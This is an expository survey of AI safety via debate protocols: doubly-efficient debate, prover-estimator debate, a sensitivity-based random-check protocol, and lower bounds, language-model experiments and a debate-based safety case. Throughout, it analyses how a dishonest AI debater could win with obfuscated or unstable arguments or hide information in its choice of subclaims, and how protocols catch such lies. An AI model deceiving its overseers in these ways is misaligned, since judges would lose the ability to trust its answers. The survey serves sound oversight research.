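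### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) avoid obfuscated arguments by having the debaters argue about an explicit computation. The computation may be a program or a plan in plain language, and some of its steps may be questions for people. Suppose it takes $T$ steps and $S$ bits of memory. The debaters halve it repeatedly, as in the proof that alternation in polynomial time gives PSPACE, until only one step is in dispute. The judge then checks that step, consulting a person if the step calls for human judgement.

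Here the honest side can win with limited computing power, even if its opponent's is unlimited. To find the wrong half, the refuter runs the computation to the halfway point and compares the result with the prover's configuration. For a computation of $2^{20}$ steps, this takes about half a million steps in the first round, a quarter of a million in the second, and about a million in all. If the computation uses 1,000 bits of memory, the judge looks at about 20 configurations, or 20,000 bits.

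Cross-examination makes the judge's work even easier. The prover writes out the whole computation and the refuter points to one faulty step, as in the faulty-gate debate with the roles swapped. In the table, $l$ is the length of a question to a person, and $K$ measures how much small errors in predicting people's answers can change the result.

| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
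|---|---|---|---|
| repeated halving | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(S\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| cross-examination | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(l\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| cross-examination, when people's answers vary | $O(K^2T\log T)$ | $O(K^2+l\log T)$ | $O(K^2)$ |

For comparison, the best known single-prover method for such computations is by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum. Its verifier takes time $S^2$, ignoring factors of $\log T$, and the method doesn't allow questions to people.

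In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The prover leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the refuter disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people about that study and ignores the rest of the review.

The constant $K$ is small if the result depends on something like the average of many answers. If the result depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, changing one answer reverses it, and $K$ may be as large as $T$. Once $K$ reaches about $\sqrt T$, the judge may need as many human judgements as there are steps, which is no fewer than without the debate.

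A constant number of judgements can still be large. To settle a disputed question, the protocol has the judge collect $192\,(150K)^2\ln 100$ answers, which is about 20 million when $K=1$. A more careful proof might need far fewer, but the current theorem doesn't show that a handful of human judgements is enough. It also guarantees the honest side only a 60 per cent chance of winning each debate, though repetition can raise this.

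The prover may also propose a solution and then argue for it. The protocols then cover every problem whose solutions a person could check by reading a polynomially long argument. If random answers are allowed, this class of problems is MA with access to human judgement, so the method reaches the limit Barnes and Christiano described.

The main condition of doubly-efficient debate is that the honest side can write out its argument in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a system may find an answer by a short computation of its own, while the version people could check is far too long for it to produce. The debaters would then have to write out only selected parts, as in the earlier recursive debates, and the problem of obfuscated arguments would return. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list these arguments as future work in the slides for their talk on doubly-efficient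 debate.

### Betting on the flaw

In a 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace the refuter with an estimator, who only has to say how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the question into $q$ subclaims, whose answers determine the answer to the question by a fixed rule.
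3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. The protocol draws one combination at random from this distribution and applies the rule. The prover gains points if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. At the end, a person judges a single claim, and this judgement takes the place of the random draw.

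Whatever one side gains, the other loses, and the stakes rise with each round.

Suppose the prover splits the possible factors of a large number into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor, when exactly one does. If neither side knows which, the estimator can give each range a 90 per cent chance of having no factor. The prover picks a range and says that 90 per cent is too low. If a person could check the range directly, the prover would gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 points one time in ten, so on average it would gain nothing. It could gain on average only if it knew something about where the factor is.

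A dishonest estimator could use the same trick against a true claim. If the claim depends on 100 steps all being correct, the estimator can insist that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be wrong. It rejects the whole claim with certainty while giving each step a 99 per cent chance of being correct. Whichever step the prover picks, the estimate for that step is off by only one percentage point.

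The protocol therefore requires the honest prover's arguments to be stable. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the overall answer is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. The value of $\rho$ is 100 for a claim that needs 100 correct steps, and 4 for a majority vote among many studies, two thirds of which support the claim. The estimator could reject that majority with certainty only if it were wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some study. When $\rho=4$, an honest prover who always pursues the estimator's largest error wins back, on average, at least four times what the estimator gained by misstating the original probability.

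The main theorem gives two bounds on the prover's average score in a debate with $d$ levels of subclaims. If the prover's argument is $\rho$-stable and it can answer every subclaim, it scores at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator. A prover who answers only a fraction $a$ of the questions correctly faces some estimator that holds its average to at most

$$\frac{a}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as desired if the estimator is large enough. With $\rho=4$ and $d=2$, an honest prover scores at least 1/64, or about 0.0156. A prover who is right 80 per cent of the time scores at most 0.0125 plus $\eta$. Training can then reward the better prover, although the difference between the scores is only about 0.003.

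The estimator needs much more computing power than the prover unless the number of subclaims, $q$, is small. Its size grows as $2^{3q}$, a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims and $2^{297}$ for 99. The size also grows as $1/\eta^2$, and $\eta$ must shrink with depth to stay below the differences in score.

The theorem shows that such an estimator exists, but not that training will find it. In the proof, the estimator initially assigns every answer the same probability, then corrects its probabilities whenever the prover could distinguish them from the true answers. It needs only a limited number of corrections, but making them requires the true answers, so nobody can run this procedure. Because the estimator also depends on the prover it faces, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover.

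The guarantee holds on average over a set of questions. If training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, and the stability and other conditions hold, the prover answers more than a fraction $1-5\varepsilon$ of the questions correctly. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires stricter conditions. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, nearly 5,000 answers in a million could still be wrong, and the theorem doesn't show which ones.

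The original preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as authors and uses the definition above.

The protocol can't distinguish a true but unstable argument from an obfuscated one, which was the problem Barnes and Christiano had posed. It denies the prover a good score in both cases. This is safe, but the judge may be unable to confirm some true claims even when both debaters know they are true. Claims that rest on mathematical proofs are an example, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a debate could have a program check such proofs and use their protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

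### Checking one claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026 by Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, covers the same stable arguments with a simpler protocol. The prover gives definite answers to the subclaims, and the refuter chooses one to examine, using probabilities based on the argument's structure.

Suppose the prover claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so the prover has misreported at least 17 of the 66. A random check of one of the 66 catches a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about 26 per cent. For a large number of papers, two thirds of which supposedly agree, at least one sixth of all the papers must be misreported, and the chance is

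$$\frac{1/6}{2/3}=\frac14.$$

If the prover says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single misreported paper can change the result. A random check of one of the 50 might then have only a 2 per cent chance of catching the lie. The protocol lets the refuter win by showing that the argument is this sensitive, so an honest prover must find a more robust one.

To cover rules other than majority votes, the protocol uses a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which equals the smallest $\rho$ for which the argument is $\rho$-stable. Call a set of subclaims sensitive if reversing all their answers would reverse the conclusion. Give each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i\ge0$ so that every sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total,

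$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i.$$

With 66 of 99 papers in favour, each sensitive set contains at least 17 of the 66, so a weight of 1/17 on each of those 66 papers is enough, for a total of about 3.9. With 50 in favour, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50. When the answers imply a false conclusion, the subclaims with wrong answers form a sensitive set. A refuter that picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights therefore picks one with a wrong answer with probability at least $1/\rho$.

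The full protocol has $d$ levels and a fixed limit on $\rho$.

1. The prover splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. These answers must imply its answer to the claim.
2. The refuter computes the sensitivity and wins at once if it exceeds the limit.
3. Otherwise, the refuter picks a subclaim at random according to the weights, and the prover splits that one next.
4. After $d$ levels, a person judges the last subclaim. The prover wins if its answer agrees with the person's.

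An honest prover always wins if it can split every claim within the limit and answer all the subclaims. A dishonest prover loses each debate with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, so the judge needs about $\rho^d$ debates to have a good chance of catching it. The table gives this number of debates for $\rho=4$ and, for comparison, the number of claims at the bottom of the full argument when every claim splits into 99.

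| Levels $d$ | $4^d$ | Debates for a 99% chance of catching a lie | Claims at the bottom of the full argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 17 | 99 |
| 2 | 16 | 72 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 64 | 293 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4,714 | 9.5 billion |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 4.8 million | $9\times10^{19}$ |

The sensitivity-based protocol uses one human judgement per debate, so five levels already need 4,714 judgements for one question. The prover answers 495 subclaims per debate, or about 2.3 million in total. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same question with a single human judgement if people's answers didn't vary, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion claims.

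The guarantee is worst-case, so it holds for each question separately. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, so each side can follow it without knowing what the other will do. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still believed that an average-case analysis was necessary, but by October four of the six had a protocol that did not need one.

The refuter in this protocol doesn't need to understand the subject. It computes weights and picks at random, so a trusted program could do its job. Finding the weights is easy for a majority vote, but an arbitrary rule with $q$ subclaims may have nearly $2^q$ sensitive sets to consider. Chen, Kalai and Xi replaced debate with a single prover under the condition that a small fraction of wrong human judgements must not change the result. This condition is a special case of low sensitivity.

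### Why random checking is hard to beat

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do much better if the judge and refuter can learn about human judgement only by querying it as a black box. In the argument with 50 of 99 papers, suppose the judge and refuter together can ask about ten papers. At least one of the 50 then has at most a 10/50 chance of being among those ten. If only that paper is misreported, the claim is false, but at least four times out of five they get the same answers as if it were true.

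For $d$ levels, each with sensitivity at least $\rho$, the proof finds a set of final claims that the judge and refuter are unlikely to ask about but whose reversal makes the original claim false. After $m$ questions, the probabilities of accepting the true and false versions can differ by at most $m/\rho^d$. To be right with probability at least $1-\delta$ in both cases, the judge and refuter therefore need at least

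$$m\ge(1-2\delta)\rho^d$$

questions. With $\rho=4$, ten levels and an error of 10 per cent, that is about 839,000. The bound applies even if the refuter is honest and sees the whole argument from the start, provided the final claims are all different questions.

This turns Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion into a theorem. If the judge treats human judgement as a black box, only small or robust arguments can be checked with few questions to it. The count includes questions that the refuter answers by predicting what a person would say. A refuter with another way to recognise where an argument is likely to go wrong could still do better. Opening the black box allows a single prover to reach PSPACE, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* considers it implausible that those methods could apply to people, since they would require something like the code for human judgement.

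### Experiments with language models

The main experiments with language-model debaters don't show whether the honest side can overcome an obfuscated argument. In the 2024 conference version of their paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite tests by Julian Michael, Akbir Khan and their colleagues as evidence that debate can help supervise capable systems. In these tests, two debaters with access to a long article quoted short passages from it to try to convince a judge of the answer to a question. Some debaters were people and others were language models. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes these tests and a later one by Zachary Kenton and colleagues as "some evidence" that debate helps certain limited language-model judges.

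In the tests with articles, the honest debater's task is fairly easy. If its opponent misrepresents the text, it can search the article for a passage that shows this, which the judge can then read. With an obfuscated argument, there is no such passage to find. Good results on reading questions are therefore weak evidence that an honest debater would win when finding the flaw takes more computing power than it has. The physics debates between people are more direct evidence, and in those the honest side often couldn't find the flaw.

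### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how debate could support one. They work on alignment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their aim is outer alignment, which means that training rewards the behaviour the developers actually want. They list four ingredients:

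- training by debate;
- guarantees about exploration, meaning how thoroughly training tries out different strategies;
- a solution to obfuscated arguments;
- good human input.

The theorems can help show that a debater is honest if it plays the game well, but they don't show that a particular system plays well. If debaters never try during training the strategies that would expose a lie, a dishonest debater may keep winning, so the sketch also needs guarantees about exploration.

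Hilton and colleagues published their sketch in May 2025, a month before the prover-estimator preprint. That protocol and its successor supply part of the missing solution by stopping an obfuscated argument from reliably winning. An honest prover still needs a stable argument for the true answer, and nobody has shown that most important questions have one. The average-case guarantee would suit a safety case only where occasional wrong answers do little harm. The worst-case guarantee avoids this problem but may need far more human judgements.

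The protocols here also need good human input, because each ends with a person judging some claim, and people can make systematic errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want future protocols to reduce the effect of such errors and to stop debaters from hiding information in their choice of subclaims. They regard prover-estimator debate as a contribution to the theoretical part of the safety case and say that many gaps remain in the rest of the case.
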